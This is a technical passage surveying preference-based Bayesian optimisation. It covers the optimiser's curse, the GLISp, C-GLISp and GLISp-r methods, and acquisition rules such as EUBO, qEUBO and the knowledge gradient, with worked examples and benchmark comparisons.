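When a prediction is noisier, w is closer to zero and the formula moves the prediction further towards μ. The 110 true utilities in the example have a mean of 0.045 and a standard deviation of 0.144. A prior with those values reduces the second group's average top prediction from 2.51 to 0.10, but the first group's only from 0.65 to 0.46. The well-measured candidates now correctly rank higher.

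With a correct prior and a correct model of the errors, this removes the bias completely. A candidate's posterior mean is its expected utility given all the data. Choosing a candidate using those same data adds no information, so the chosen candidate's expected utility is still its posterior mean, however many candidates there are and whatever rule we use to choose. This is true on average over utilities drawn from the prior, but for one particular person, the chosen candidate's posterior mean can still be too high.

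A prior that is too wide can leave the problem almost unchanged. If τ were 10 instead of 0.144, a prediction of 2.51 would be entirely plausible under the prior, so the formula would reduce it only to 2.48 and the poorly measured group would win again. A prior that is too narrow pulls an excellent but poorly measured candidate back towards the average, and a rule that uses only the posterior mean may never test it.

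Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the candidates jointly inform the prior. That can work well with 110 separate predictions. It is less reliable for a Gaussian process fitted to a dozen comparisons, which may be too few to determine its length-scale and variance. The sine wave sampled at its crests is an example of this estimate going completely wrong.

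A perfect posterior corrects the overrating, but its mean is still a flawed rule for choosing the next comparison because it ignores what the answer might reveal. For example, setting 8 can have a higher expected cost than the incumbent and still have a one-in-three chance of being better. The posterior mean is the right basis for a final choice if the aim is the best average result.

### When minimising the surrogate is harmless

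The surrogate's errors do no harm if they leave the ranking of the candidates unchanged. In Wahi's example, a scorer adds the same constant to every true score, so every score is wrong, but selecting the highest one still selects the best output. Doubling every utility would also preserve the ranking. In fact, only the top of the ranking has to be right. On a test problem with two parameters, Bemporad and Piga's full method, which also explores, got close to the optimum with 25 samples, although the surrogate's shape was quite different from the true function's.

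Small errors in the surrogate can do only limited damage, even when they change the ranking. If every predicted utility is within e of the truth, after allowing for the arbitrary zero and scale, the surrogate's best point is at most 2e worse than the true best. In the worst case, the predicted utility is e too high at the surrogate's best point and e too low at the true best.

Dense data can keep the errors this small if the function is smooth enough that no valley lies between neighbouring samples. Jones fits a Gaussian process to 21 measurements of a standard two-parameter test function, and the two contour maps are so close that some people don't notice any difference. A few more evaluations should then be enough to locate the optimum accurately. Sampling this densely soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. Trying every combination of whole numbers from 0 to 10 takes 11 trials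 for one parameter and 161,051 for five. Zhu's car controller had five parameters, and she ran 50 trials.

The last harmless case is a cost with a single valley, where searching close to the incumbent is a sensible way to reach the bottom. The surrogate still has to follow the slope correctly, or the search can stop too early, as it did in Jones's example with the spline. It is harder to know that there is only one valley. Alice's preference for room temperature had three peaks, and a few comparisons around one of them would not have revealed the others. Someone who only wants to improve on a setting they already like can ignore this problem, and Jones discusses at length how well response surfaces work for that kind of local search.

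### Which candidate to return

After the last comparison, the software has to recommend a solution. The two obvious choices are the surrogate's optimum and the incumbent, and Bemporad and Piga's published algorithm returns the incumbent.

The surrogate's optimum draws on all the answers, and it can be better than anything the person has tried because it can lie between the tested settings. However, the optimiser's curse is stronger there than anywhere else in the range. How much this matters depends largely on how far the optimum is from the samples. In the running example, the choice is between 1 and 1.10, which makes very little difference. The fit without a weight penalty would recommend 10, which nobody has tested. For a chemical reactor or a car, an untested setting could also be dangerous.

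Returning the incumbent avoids extrapolation, but the incumbent can never be better than the best setting tried, and after a long search it may be worse. Suppose the best setting is found on run 11 of 50 and is then compared with 39 worse challengers, each with a 5% chance of winning by mistake. The chance that it is still the incumbent after all 39 comparisons is 0.95³⁹, or about 14%. Losing it usually does less harm than this figure suggests, because many challengers are small variations on the incumbent and replacing it with one of those makes little difference to the result. The search may also return to the same region later.

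A compromise is to use the surrogate to choose only among settings the person has tried, which still draws on the whole record of answers. If a setting wins ten comparisons and then loses one to a new setting, a Gaussian process can still rate the old setting higher, because its likelihood allows for mistakes. GLISp's fit is less useful here because it satisfies every answer if it can. The new setting beat the old one, and the old one beat all the others, so GLISp can satisfy every answer by ranking the new setting first, and it would do so.

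It is better to keep several questions for a final comparison of the surrogate's optimum with the incumbent, since a single answer may be wrong. If each answer has a 73% chance of being correct, the majority of five independent answers is right about 88% of the time. The repeats should include fresh trials of both settings where possible, because five judgements of the same lucky run would all contain the same error.

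Developers who train a language model against a reward model cannot fall back on the best response that a person has compared, because the model has to answer new prompts. They release a model optimised against this surrogate, so they have to limit how far the optimisation goes and check the trained model's responses with new human judgements.

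## Adding a bonus for distance from past samples

GLISp keeps the search from settling around the incumbent by giving each candidate a bonus for being far from everything the person has tried. Bemporad (2019), in *Global optimization via inverse distance weighting and radial basis functions*, used such a bonus for functions that a computer can measure, and Bemporad and Piga carried it over to comparisons. Their main rule picks the candidate with the lowest value of

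a(x) = f(x) / ΔF − δ z(x)

where f is the fitted cost, ΔF is the gap between the highest and lowest fitted costs among the samples, z is the distance bonus, and δ is a weight that the user chooses. The bonus is

z(x) = arctan( 1 / (1/d₁² + … + 1/d_N²) )

where dᵢ is the distance from x to sample i. Close to a sample, one term in the sum is huge, so z is almost zero, and at the sample itself z is exactly zero. Far from every sample, all the terms are small and z is large. The arctangent makes the bonus level off below π/2, or about 1.57. Without it, the bonus would grow with the square of the distance.

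The rule divides the fitted cost by ΔF because the scale of that cost is arbitrary. In the running example, the margin was 1 and the fitted costs at the samples covered a range of 1. Bemporad and Piga set the margin in their benchmarks to 1 divided by the number of trials. With 50 trials, the margin is 0.02, and the same two answers would give a range of 0.02. Without the division, a δ that suited the first fit would be 50 times too large for the second.

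The bonus depends only on where the samples are, so errors in the surrogate don't affect it. In Jones's example of a sine wave sampled only at its crests, where the Gaussian process predicted no chance of improvement, a distance bonus would still be positive between the samples. However, a bounded bonus cannot outweigh an extremely high predicted cost. The thin plate spline gave setting 8 a cost of about 26, and with δ at 2 the bonus is at most 3.14, so the rule would not choose that setting.

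### Near the incumbent or at the edge

In the running example the person has tried 0, 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and preferred 1, while a better valley lies around 8. With distances measured on that scale, the rule gives these values:

| Setting | Fitted cost / ΔF | Bonus z | a(x) with δ = 0.5 | a(x) with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | −0.966 | 0.010 | −0.971 | −0.976 |
| 2 | −0.410 | 0.418 | −0.619 | −0.828 |
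| 8 | −0.007 | 1.495 | −0.754 | −1.502 |
| 10 | −0.005 | 1.528 | −0.769 | −1.533 |

When δ is 0, the rule minimises the surrogate and proposes about 1.10. As δ increases, the proposal rises gradually to about 1.18, then jumps to 10 when δ reaches about 0.64 and stays there for all larger values. No value of δ makes the rule propose 8.

So a small change in δ can replace a cautious local search with a trial at the limit of the range, and the user cannot know in advance which value of δ will cause the switch. The fitted cost is nearly flat far from the samples, so the bonus determines the next trial there, and the point farthest from the samples is often on the boundary. With several parameters, it is often a corner, where every parameter is at its limit. Extreme controller settings can be useless or unsafe, so Zhu and colleagues let the engineer interrupt a dangerous run and still compare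 it with another, for example by how long each lasted.

A trial at the edge can still be useful. Suppose the person compares 10 with 1 and prefers 1. If we refit the surrogate with the same width and margin and keep δ at 1, the next proposal is about 6.7, in the middle of the largest gap between samples. If 6.7 is on the slope of the deeper valley and beats 1, the search has escaped the shallower one.

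The value 0.64 depends on the units of distance. GLISp rescales every parameter to run from −1 to 1 before it computes distances. This shrinks the distances in this example and so reduces the bonus. If the bumps keep the same width relative to the range, the switch comes at a δ of about 1.28. The δ of 2 that Bemporad and Piga use in their benchmarks would still put the first proposal at 10.

### Choosing the likeliest winner

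Bemporad and Piga's second rule has no δ. It picks the candidate with the highest probability of beating the incumbent, using the probabilistic interpretation of the radial-basis fit. For each possible answer (better, about the same or worse), the formula takes the slack that the current surrogate would need to accommodate it. With every penalty set to 1,

P(better) = exp(−s_better) / ( exp(−s_better) + exp(−s_same) + exp(−s_worse) )

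where s is the slack. For setting 1.10 the slacks are 0.98, 0 and 1.02, which gives a 22% chance of winning, compared with 7% for setting 8.

This rule also selects 1.10. The probability of winning does not depend on distance from the samples, and when the penalties are equal, it always rises as the fitted cost falls. The point most likely to win is therefore always the surrogate's minimum, so the rule is equivalent to the naive procedure.

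Without δ, the user has one less parameter to tune, but the rule no longer explores. Bemporad and Piga note that the distance bonus can also be added to the second rule, which reintroduces δ.

### GLISp's benchmarks

Bemporad and Piga tested both rules on ten standard functions with two to eight parameters, running each method 20 times per function. They compared the rules with Brochu and colleagues' method, which uses a Gaussian process with expected improvement and so takes into account the size of a likely gain over the incumbent. All the methods spent about a third of their trials on an initial random spread. A computer compared the true function values to answer each query, so the answers were always correct.

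The paper reports that both GLISp rules got closer to the minimum than the Gaussian process did, though its introduction more cautiously calls their performance "similar and sometimes better". Some of the advantage may come from the Gaussian process method using Laplace's approximation, since Benavoli and colleagues later got better results with the exact posterior.

GLISp also usually needed less computing time. On the eight-parameter Rosenbrock function, its main rule took 68 seconds per run and the Gaussian process took 306. On a two-parameter function with six humps, GLISp took 1.2 seconds and the Gaussian process took 14.6. The times were almost equal on the six-parameter Hartman function, at 58 and 61 seconds. GLISp spent 40% to 80% of its time choosing the width of the bumps. The difference in speed matters little when each trial is a long simulation, but it could matter to a designer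 waiting for the next pair of pictures.

The two GLISp rules performed about equally well. If the penalties were equal, the second rule only minimised the surrogate, so the distance bonus probably contributed little on these functions. Most of the exploration may have come from the initial spread of samples.

One further test included inconsistent answers. The task was to choose how much weight an image classifier should give to each of four classes when some mistakes cost more than others. The simulated user's cost varied at random by up to 15% either way. After 40 trials, GLISp found weights with a cost of 2,244, compared with 2,585 for equal weights and 2,201 for the best weights found by direct search. GLISp therefore achieved almost 90% of the improvement that direct search did, but a person who gets tired or changes their mind would be less consistent than this simulated user.

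### A bonus that fades

Previtali and colleagues found that GLISp explores less as the search goes on, whether or not it has found the best region. Every new sample adds a positive term to the sum inside z, so the bonus falls everywhere. The bonus may also be small from the start, because it can approach its maximum only if the range is wide enough. ΔF measures the spread of the fitted cost only at the samples, but the surrogate can vary much more elsewhere. On one test function with ten samples, the bonus was 10 to 100 times smaller than the scaled surrogate.

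The running example shows how quickly this can happen. With the range rescaled and δ at 2, the first proposal is 10. If 10 loses, the next proposal is about 1.10 rather than 6.7, because the largest available bonus has fallen from 0.75 to 0.18. To reach 6.7, δ would have to be about 5.4.

Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, changed the bonus for a related reason: they had seen searches get stuck in local minima. Let S(x) be the sum of inverse squared distances from x to the samples, and let S\* be the same sum at the incumbent, leaving out the incumbent itself. After N of N_max trials the new bonus is

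(1 − N/N_max) arctan( S\* / S(x) ) + (N/N_max) arctan( 1 / S(x) )

The first part measures how isolated a candidate is compared with the incumbent. Because it is a ratio, it does not depend on the units, and it does not necessarily shrink as samples are added. It dominates early and fades as the budget runs out, leaving GLISp's original bonus. In the example, with a budget of 50 trials and δ set to 2, this version does propose 6.7 after 10 has lost.

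C-GLISp is mainly for constraints that nobody can write down in advance, such as which settings make a controller unstable. After each trial, the person also says whether the setting was feasible and whether the result was satisfactory. The software averages these past labels, giving nearby samples the most weight, to estimate the probability that a new candidate will be feasible and the probability that it will be satisfactory. It penalises candidates with low probabilities, but reduces the penalty when the estimates predict past labels badly. In GLISp, the only sign that a setting is infeasible is that it loses a comparison.

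On the hardest of three test problems, 96 of 100 C-GLISp runs ended at a feasible setting, compared with 66 for GLISp and 33 for a Gaussian process with expected improvement. But no C-GLISp run came within 5% of the optimum, while 28 GLISp runs did. Among runs that ended at a feasible setting, GLISp's median result was better on all three problems. Zhu and colleagues conclude that C-GLISp is preferable where an infeasible trial is expensive or dangerous. C-GLISp also had more information than the other two methods, which received only comparisons.

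### Rescaling and cycling in GLISp-r

GLISp-r, Previtali and colleagues' own version, makes the two terms comparable at every step. It picks the candidate with the lowest value of

α f̄(x) + (1 − α) z̄(x)

where f̄ is the fitted cost and z̄ is the distance term, each rescaled to run from roughly 0 to 1. The distance term is 1 at a sample and close to 0 at the most isolated points. The weight α replaces δ and works in the opposite direction: at 1 the rule looks only at the surrogate, and at 0 only at distance. (The paper calls this weight δ too.)

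Rescaling the terms requires their typical highest and lowest values over the whole range. The samples alone can't provide these values, because the bonus is zero at every sample. Previtali and colleagues show that the distance function is flat at the midpoint between two samples, and that the bonus usually has a local peak there. They therefore group the samples into clusters and evaluate both terms at the midpoints between cluster centres, as well as at the samples and two opposite corners of the range.

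The weight also cycles through 0.95, 0.7, 0.35 and 0 during the search. The software keeps the current weight if a new candidate beats the incumbent and otherwise moves to the next value, so a run of failures leads to wider exploration.

In the running example, the search leaves the neighbourhood of 1 when α falls below about 0.51. This threshold stays at about 0.51 after 10 loses a comparison, whereas GLISp's threshold for δ rises from 1.28 to 5.4. An α of 0.95 or 0.7 would keep the proposal near 1.10, while an α of 0.35 or 0 would move it to 6.7.

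Previtali and colleagues compared the methods on nine functions, with 100 runs each and a budget of 200 samples. The answers again came from formulas and were always consistent. A run counted as solved if it closed more than 95% of the gap between its first sample and the optimum. The test used only the new bonus from C-GLISp, since there were no hidden constraints. The last column shows GLISp-r with α fixed at 0.

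| Function | Parameters | GLISp | C-GLISp | GLISp-r | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemporad | 1 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gramacy-Lee | 1 | 31% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Ackley | 2 | 24% | 8% | 28% | 1% |
| Bukin 6 | 2 | 99% | 60% | 78% | 16% |
| Levy 13 | 2 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Adjiman | 2 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Rosenbrock | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Step 2 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
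| Salomon | 5 | 18% | 17% | 14% | 0% |

On average, GLISp-r solved 79.8% of the runs, C-GLISp 76.1% and GLISp 70.7%. But GLISp-r's lead over GLISp comes entirely from the two functions with one parameter. On the other seven, GLISp solved slightly more, 76% against 74%, mainly because of Bukin 6, where searching close to the incumbent helps. With α fixed at 0.95, so that the surrogate nearly always determined the next sample, GLISp-r solved 68.1%, not far below GLISp. This supports the paper's conclusion that GLISp explores very little.

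More exploration did not always make the search slower. On the six functions that GLISp solved in at least half of its runs, the median number of samples needed averaged about 16 for GLISp, 22 for GLISp-r and 62 for C-GLISp. Nearly all of GLISp-r's delay came from Bukin 6, where it needed 58 samples to GLISp's 24. GLISp-r also took 31% more computing time than GLISp, which is negligible if each trial takes minutes.

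*Surrogate-based methods for black-box and preference-based optimization in control systems* (Previtali, 2024) later extended GLISp-r to handle unknown constraints and included a case study on tuning controllers.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Previtali and colleagues present GLISp-r as the first preference-based method of its kind with a proof that it converges to the best candidate. The theorem assumes conditions that guarantee a best candidate exists, an unlimited number of comparisons, and a cycle that includes a weight of 0. With that weight in the cycle, the search chooses samples by distance alone infinitely many times, unless it keeps improving on the incumbent for ever. According to the proof, the samples become dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every point, as Törn and Žilinskas's theorem requires.

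There is a gap in the proof. Each of these exploratory samples is supposed to be at least some fixed distance from all earlier ones, but a bounded range has room for only finitely many such samples.

With four or more parameters, the conclusion itself can fail. The sum of inverse squared distances is then superharmonic, so its minimum is always on the boundary, where at least one parameter is at its limit. If the cycle contains only 0, which the theorem allows, every sample after the initial ones lies on the boundary and the interior never fills up. Consistent with this, the distance-only version solved no further runs after its initial samples in the benchmarks with five parameters. The full cycle also takes steps guided by the surrogate, which can land in the interior, but nothing guarantees that they will fill it.

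Previtali and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no convergence rate, even where the samples become dense. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proves a convergence rate for the solution reported by its Gaussian-process method, which chooses candidates optimistically within a confidence set.

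## Rules that value the better option of the pair

GLISp and GLISp-r explore by distance, so someone has to set the weight of distance relative to the fitted cost. A Gaussian process gives every candidate a mean and a standard deviation, both in units of utility, so a rule can use them to calculate how much a question is likely to improve the final result without a hand-set weight. A candidate scores well if its mean is high, or if its standard deviation is large enough that it might turn out to be excellent.

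### Expected improvement without a known incumbent

Expected improvement comes from problems in which every trial returns a number. If the best number so far is y\*, a candidate x that turns out better gains u(x) − y\*. One that turns out worse gains nothing, because the user keeps the old best. When the surrogate gives x a mean μ and a standard deviation s, the average gain is

(μ − y\*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (μ − y\*) / s

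Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, not the radial basis function of the earlier sections.

Comparisons never supply y\*, the incumbent's value, because the person's answers show only that the incumbent beat its rivals. The usual substitute is the incumbent's posterior mean. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule of Brochu's that uses this substitute. One option is the tested candidate with the highest posterior mean, and the other is the candidate with the highest expected improvement over that mean.

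The substitute treats the incumbent's estimated value as exact, so it can overstate or understate the gain. Suppose the incumbent has a mean of 1.0, and an uncorrelated challenger has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The formula gives the challenger an expected improvement of 0.143. If the incumbent's standard deviation is also 1.0, the true figure is 0.282, because the incumbent may be worse than its estimate.

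For a close neighbour of the incumbent, the formula instead overstates the value of the pair. Suppose both utilities have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and their correlation is 0.99. The formula gives 0.399, but because the utilities are so strongly correlated, the better of the two is on average only 0.056 above the incumbent. A rule that overrates close neighbours by a factor of seven will keep choosing them. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020), which adapted expected improvement to preferences over several options at once, remarks that such rules are known to over-exploit.

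### The expected utility of the best option

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, avoid the problem by scoring the pair as a whole. Their setting was experiments with several measured outcomes, such as vehicle designs, where an engineer compares whole sets of outcomes. The score is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

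EUBO(x₁, x₂) = E[ max( u(x₁), u(x₂) ) ]

The average is over the posterior. To calculate it, write the larger utility as u(x₂) plus whatever x₁ adds when it is better:

max( u(x₁), u(x₂) ) = u(x₂) + max( u(x₁) − u(x₂), 0 )

If the posterior is Gaussian, the difference u(x₁) − u(x₂) is normal. Its mean is Δ = μ₁ − μ₂ and its variance is s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2c, where c is the covariance of the two utilities. The last term is then an expected improvement over zero, so

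EUBO(x₁, x₂) = μ₂ + Δ Φ(Δ/s) + s φ(Δ/s)

Neither utility has to be known. The covariance also removes any error that the two candidates share, which corrects the overrating of neighbours.

Take four candidates whose utilities are independent:

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating A | EUBO when paired with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 24% | 1.020 |
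| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 24% | 1.144 |
| D | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2% | 1.013 |

EUBO picks A and C, whereas a rule that ranked candidates by their means would pick A and B. B and C are almost equally likely to be better than A, so a rule based on the chance of winning would barely separate them. But when C beats A, it does so by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.08 for B. D is even more uncertain than C, but its mean is so low that it hardly ever beats A.

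EUBO can choose both options or only one. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) describes EUBO as commonly used and notes that one option can be fixed at the last trial or the best trial so far, so that each question requires only one new experiment. Nielsen and colleagues' earlier rule for personalising hearing aids amounts to EUBO with one option fixed at the winner of the previous question.

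### What an answer is worth

EUBO measures the quality of the options on the screen, but the user benefits from the candidate that the software recommends at the end, which may be a different one. The knowledge gradient measures that benefit directly. The software recommends the candidate with the highest posterior mean, and the user's answer to a comparison changes the posterior, so it can also change the recommendation. The knowledge gradient of a pair is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after the user compares the two options.

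*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) derives the knowledge gradient by dropping expected improvement's assumption that the final recommendation must be a candidate already tested. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) states that the two rules are identical if that restriction is restored and the measurements are numerical and noise-free.

For the four candidates, if the person never makes mistakes, the values are:

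| Pair | EUBO | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.020 | 0.020 |
| A and C | 1.144 | 0.144 |
| A and D | 1.013 | 0.013 |
| B and C | 1.070 | 0.139 |
| B and D | 0.915 | 0.012 |
| C and D | 0.386 | 0 |

For pairs that include A, the knowledge gradient is EUBO minus 1.0, the expected utility of recommending A immediately. For other pairs, it is higher than EUBO minus 1.0. Comparing B with C is nearly as useful as comparing A with C. If C wins, the software recommends C, and if B wins, it recommends A, which is better than B or C. Comparing C with D is worthless because the software would still recommend A whichever won.

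The pair A and C ranks first in both columns. Lin and colleagues proved that, when answers are noise-free, any pair that maximises EUBO also maximises the knowledge gradient. The proof has two steps.

1. The software could always recommend the winner of the comparison, which without mistakes is the better option. The expected utility of its recommendation after the answer is therefore at least the pair's EUBO.
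2. Any pair leads to two possible recommendations, one for each answer. Those two recommendations can themselves form a pair, and its EUBO is at least the expected utility that the original pair leads to. For B and C, the recommendations are A and C, and their EUBO of 1.144 exceeds the 1.139 expected after comparing B with C.

So the pair with the highest EUBO leads to the best expected recommendation. This makes EUBO "one-step optimal", meaning that it would be the best rule if the next question were the last, but it does not account for later questions. It is also fast, because it does not require a search for the new recommendation under each possible answer.

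Astudillo and colleagues extended the rule to q options, from which the person picks a favourite. Their version, qEUBO, is the expected utility of the best of the q options, and it is also one-step optimal when the person's choices are noise-free. With more than two options it has no simple formula, so the software estimates it from random samples of the posterior.

### When the person makes mistakes

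With noise, the worse option sometimes wins, but the resulting loss is limited because mistakes are common only when the two utilities are close, and then a mistake loses little utility. In the probit model, the average loss is the utility gap multiplied by the chance of a mistake. It peaks at about 0.17σ, when the gap is 0.75σ.

Lin and colleagues use a looser version of this fact to bound the loss from using EUBO. With noise σ, the knowledge gradient of EUBO's pair is at least the best noise-free value minus 0.30σ. They write this loss as 0.43λ, where λ is the noise added to each candidate separately. For logistic noise, Astudillo and colleagues obtain 0.28σ for pairs, 0.60σ for four options and 0.81σ for six.

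These guarantees are useful only when the noise is small compared with the possible gain. In the example, the best noise-free gain is 0.144. With σ at 1, the probit lower bound on the gain from EUBO's pair is −0.16, which every pair meets because a knowledge gradient is never negative. The bound becomes positive, and therefore informative, when σ falls below about 0.48.

Noise also affects some pairs much more than others. Suppose two candidates have equal means and equal variances, and σ is 1. If the standard deviation of their difference is also 1, a noisy answer is worth 71% of a perfect one. If it is 0.1, as it might be for two neighbouring settings, a noisy answer is worth only 10% of a perfect one. EUBO values both pairs as if the answers were perfect, so it can choose pairs whose difference the person can hardly detect.

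### Leaving the incumbent out

Expected improvement also has a version for pairs. It takes the better of the two options and averages how far it exceeds the incumbent's posterior mean, counting any shortfall as zero. In the four-candidate example, this version also picks A and C. But if A has already won many comparisons, reducing its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01, C and D score higher than A and C (0.154 against 0.146). A can no longer exceed its own mean by much, so D adds more to the score because it has a small chance of being excellent.

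The rule therefore selects C and D, even though comparing them has no value. Leaving out A would make sense if each trial returned a number, because measuring A again would add nothing. But when trials return comparisons, the quickest way to find out whether C is better than A is to compare the two, and EUBO still selects that pair.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that this mistake can last for ever. Their case also has four options. Two have known utilities, 0 and −1. The other two are either both better than 0, at 1 and ½ in some order, or both worse, at −½ and −1 in some order. The chance that both are better than 0 is less than one in three. Expected improvement always compares these two uncertain options with each other. The answers gradually show which of them is better, but never whether either is above 0, so the software never stops recommending the option with utility 0. EUBO would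 compare one of the uncertain options with the option with utility 0, and the paper proves that it eventually finds the best option in cases like this.

This situation is common, for example when a company has a product that works reasonably well, knows precisely how it performs, and wants to find out whether something else is better. Astudillo and colleagues simulated this on a test function with seven parameters by starting with many comparisons between one good setting and random ones. Expected improvement stalled, while qEUBO kept getting closer to the optimum.

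The main experiments covered six problems with four to seven parameters, and started with random questions before each rule chose 150 more. Three of the problems came from data, including people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. When each question had two options, qEUBO did best on every problem except the design of a car cab. Expected improvement usually came second, and did about as well as qEUBO in the early questions, before the incumbent was well known. qEUBO's lead was largest when answers were most reliable, as the theory suggests. It took 7 to 12 seconds to choose a question, compared with 6 to 9 for expected improvement.

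Showing four options at a time reached the same quality in fewer questions, and showing six helped little more. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* had found only a marginal benefit from showing more than two. Neither comparison includes the extra time a person needs to look at four options instead of two.

### An exact formula for the knowledge gradient

Calculating the knowledge gradient itself would account for the noise that EUBO ignores. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) explains that the knowledge gradient has no explicit formula for numerical measurements. The measurement could take any value, and each value could move the highest point of the posterior mean, so the software can only approximate the average over all the possibilities.

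A comparison has just two possible answers, so the average has two terms:

KG(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁ wins) · max E[u(x) | x₁ wins] + P(x₂ wins) · max E[u(x) | x₂ wins] − max μ(x)

Each maximum is over all candidates x. The remaining difficulty was the posterior mean after an answer. A comparison makes the posterior lopsided, and earlier work had avoided calculating its mean. Wu and Gardner showed that this mean has a simple formula. Let v be the variance of u(x₁) − u(x₂), and let τ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(v + 1), with σ set to 1. Then

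P(x₁ wins) = Φ(τ)

E[u(x) | x₁ wins] = μ(x) + [ φ(τ) / Φ(τ) ] · Cov( u(x), u(x₁) − u(x₂) ) / √(v + 1)

Swapping x₁ and x₂ gives the formulas for the other answer. In the probit model, x₁ wins exactly when u(x₁) − u(x₂) plus a normal error is above zero. This sum and u(x) are jointly normal, so the derivation uses an existing formula for the mean of one normal variable when a correlated one is known to be positive.

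The ratio φ(τ)/Φ(τ) is large when x₁ was unlikely to win, so a surprising answer moves the posterior further. The covariance extends this update to other candidates, raising the estimated values of those that resemble the winner and lowering the values of those that resemble the loser.

For A and C with σ at 1, C has a 31% chance of winning. If it wins, its mean rises from 0.3 to 1.10 and it becomes the recommendation. If A wins, A stays the recommendation with a mean of 1.004. The knowledge gradient is

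0.689 × 1.004 + 0.311 × 1.102 − 1.0 = 0.034

which is about a quarter of its noise-free value. B and C are worth 0.022, and the other four pairs are worth nothing. If B beat A, for example, A's mean would fall to 0.99 and B's would rise only to 0.91, so the software would still recommend A. A run of wins for B could change that. The knowledge gradient misses this because it looks only one answer ahead.

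The two maximisations over x still need a numerical search. Wu and Gardner combine this search with the search for the pair by treating the two future recommendations as extra unknowns. With seven parameters, the software then searches over 28 numbers, compared with 14 for EUBO. The formula still starts from a Gaussian approximation to the current posterior.

### How the rules compare

Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient formula on six standard functions with two to seven parameters, running each rule 20 times per function. Every run began with four random pairs per parameter, and the rule then chose 100 more. The simulated person got 10% of comparisons among the top 1% of candidates wrong in one set of tests and 30% in another. With 10% errors, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, expected improvement and random questions on all but one function. With 30% errors, it beat them in nearly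 all cases.

The expected-improvement rule was surprisingly competitive with both EUBO and the knowledge gradient in Wu and Gardner's experiments. They used a standard version for numerical measurements that selects two candidates at once. Their only adaptation to comparisons was to use the highest posterior mean among the tested candidates as the incumbent's value. The rule's success does not contradict the stalling that Astudillo and colleagues found, which depends on an incumbent whose utility is already known precisely. A search that starts from random pairs and stops after 100 questions may never learn an incumbent's utility that precisely.

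Wu and Gardner also looked at where the questions fell on the two-parameter Levy function, this time with noise-free answers. Both EUBO and the knowledge gradient found the region of the optimum. After that, EUBO compared nearly identical options at the estimated optimum. The knowledge gradient placed its options on either side of the estimate, so the answers showed which way the utility slopes. After 50 questions, EUBO's gap to the best possible utility was slightly smaller, at 0.0182 compared with 0.0191.

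That is a small difference in a single case, but it has a plausible cause. The knowledge gradient's formula assumed a noise of 1 when there was none, so it undervalued close pairs that the simulated person could tell apart. A real person might not be able to tell them apart, and then EUBO's pairs would be wasteful. So which rule is better near the optimum depends on whether the assumed noise is right.

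Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, found much larger differences, in both directions. They gave each rule 150 comparisons, no initial data and the same kind of surrogate, and averaged 50 runs. On a scale where 1 is the optimum, the results were:

| Function | Parameters | Knowledge gradient | EUBO | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.887 |
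| Hartmann | 6 | 0.874 | 0.211 | 0.143 |

EUBO's result on the Hartmann function is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Astudillo and colleagues, where qEUBO beat all its rivals on the six-parameter Hartmann function. Astudillo and colleagues began their runs with 24 random questions, while Haltia and colleagues began with none. Without an initial spread of samples, a rule that tends to exploit early could settle on a poor region. The two teams also fitted their surrogates differently, so the starting data may not fully explain the difference in results.

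The fit of the surrogate seems to matter. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) ran qEUBO with the correct length-scale and with one learned from the answers, and found that its performance was sensitive to the change. *LILO* (2025) compared several rules for choosing questions within the same system and found no substantial differences, though qEUBO had a slight advantage. Improving the surrogate may be a better use of limited effort than replacing EUBO with the knowledge gradient.

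With dozens of parameters, finding the pair to compare becomes difficult in itself. In tests by Menn and colleagues, qEUBO's computing time rose from 33 seconds with six parameters to 4,921 seconds with 64, partly because the larger problem used ten times as many questions. GLISp took 94 seconds on the larger problem. Menn and colleagues propose searching for new candidates only in a region around the incumbent, which grows after a run of wins and shrinks after a run of losses. The software can still use qEUBO within that region. On two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 settings, this approach gave the best final results of all the methods tested. Those searches started from the best of several random trials per setting. Without a promising start, the purely local methods were less reliable.

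## Rules that seek information, sample from the posterior or use confidence bounds

EUBO and the knowledge gradient score a question by the utility it is likely to lead to. Other acquisition rules are less direct. Some select the question that would give the most information about the person's utility. Others pick candidates at random, in proportion to their chance of being best, or score each candidate by the highest or lowest utility consistent with the answers so far.

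### How much an answer can teach

The mutual information between an answer and the utility is the amount by which we expect the answer to reduce our uncertainty about the utility. For a comparison of x₁ and x₂ it is

I = H( average of p ) − average of H(p)

where p is the probability that x₁ wins under one particular utility function, and both averages are over the posterior. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an outcome with two possibilities, measured in bits. It is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain.

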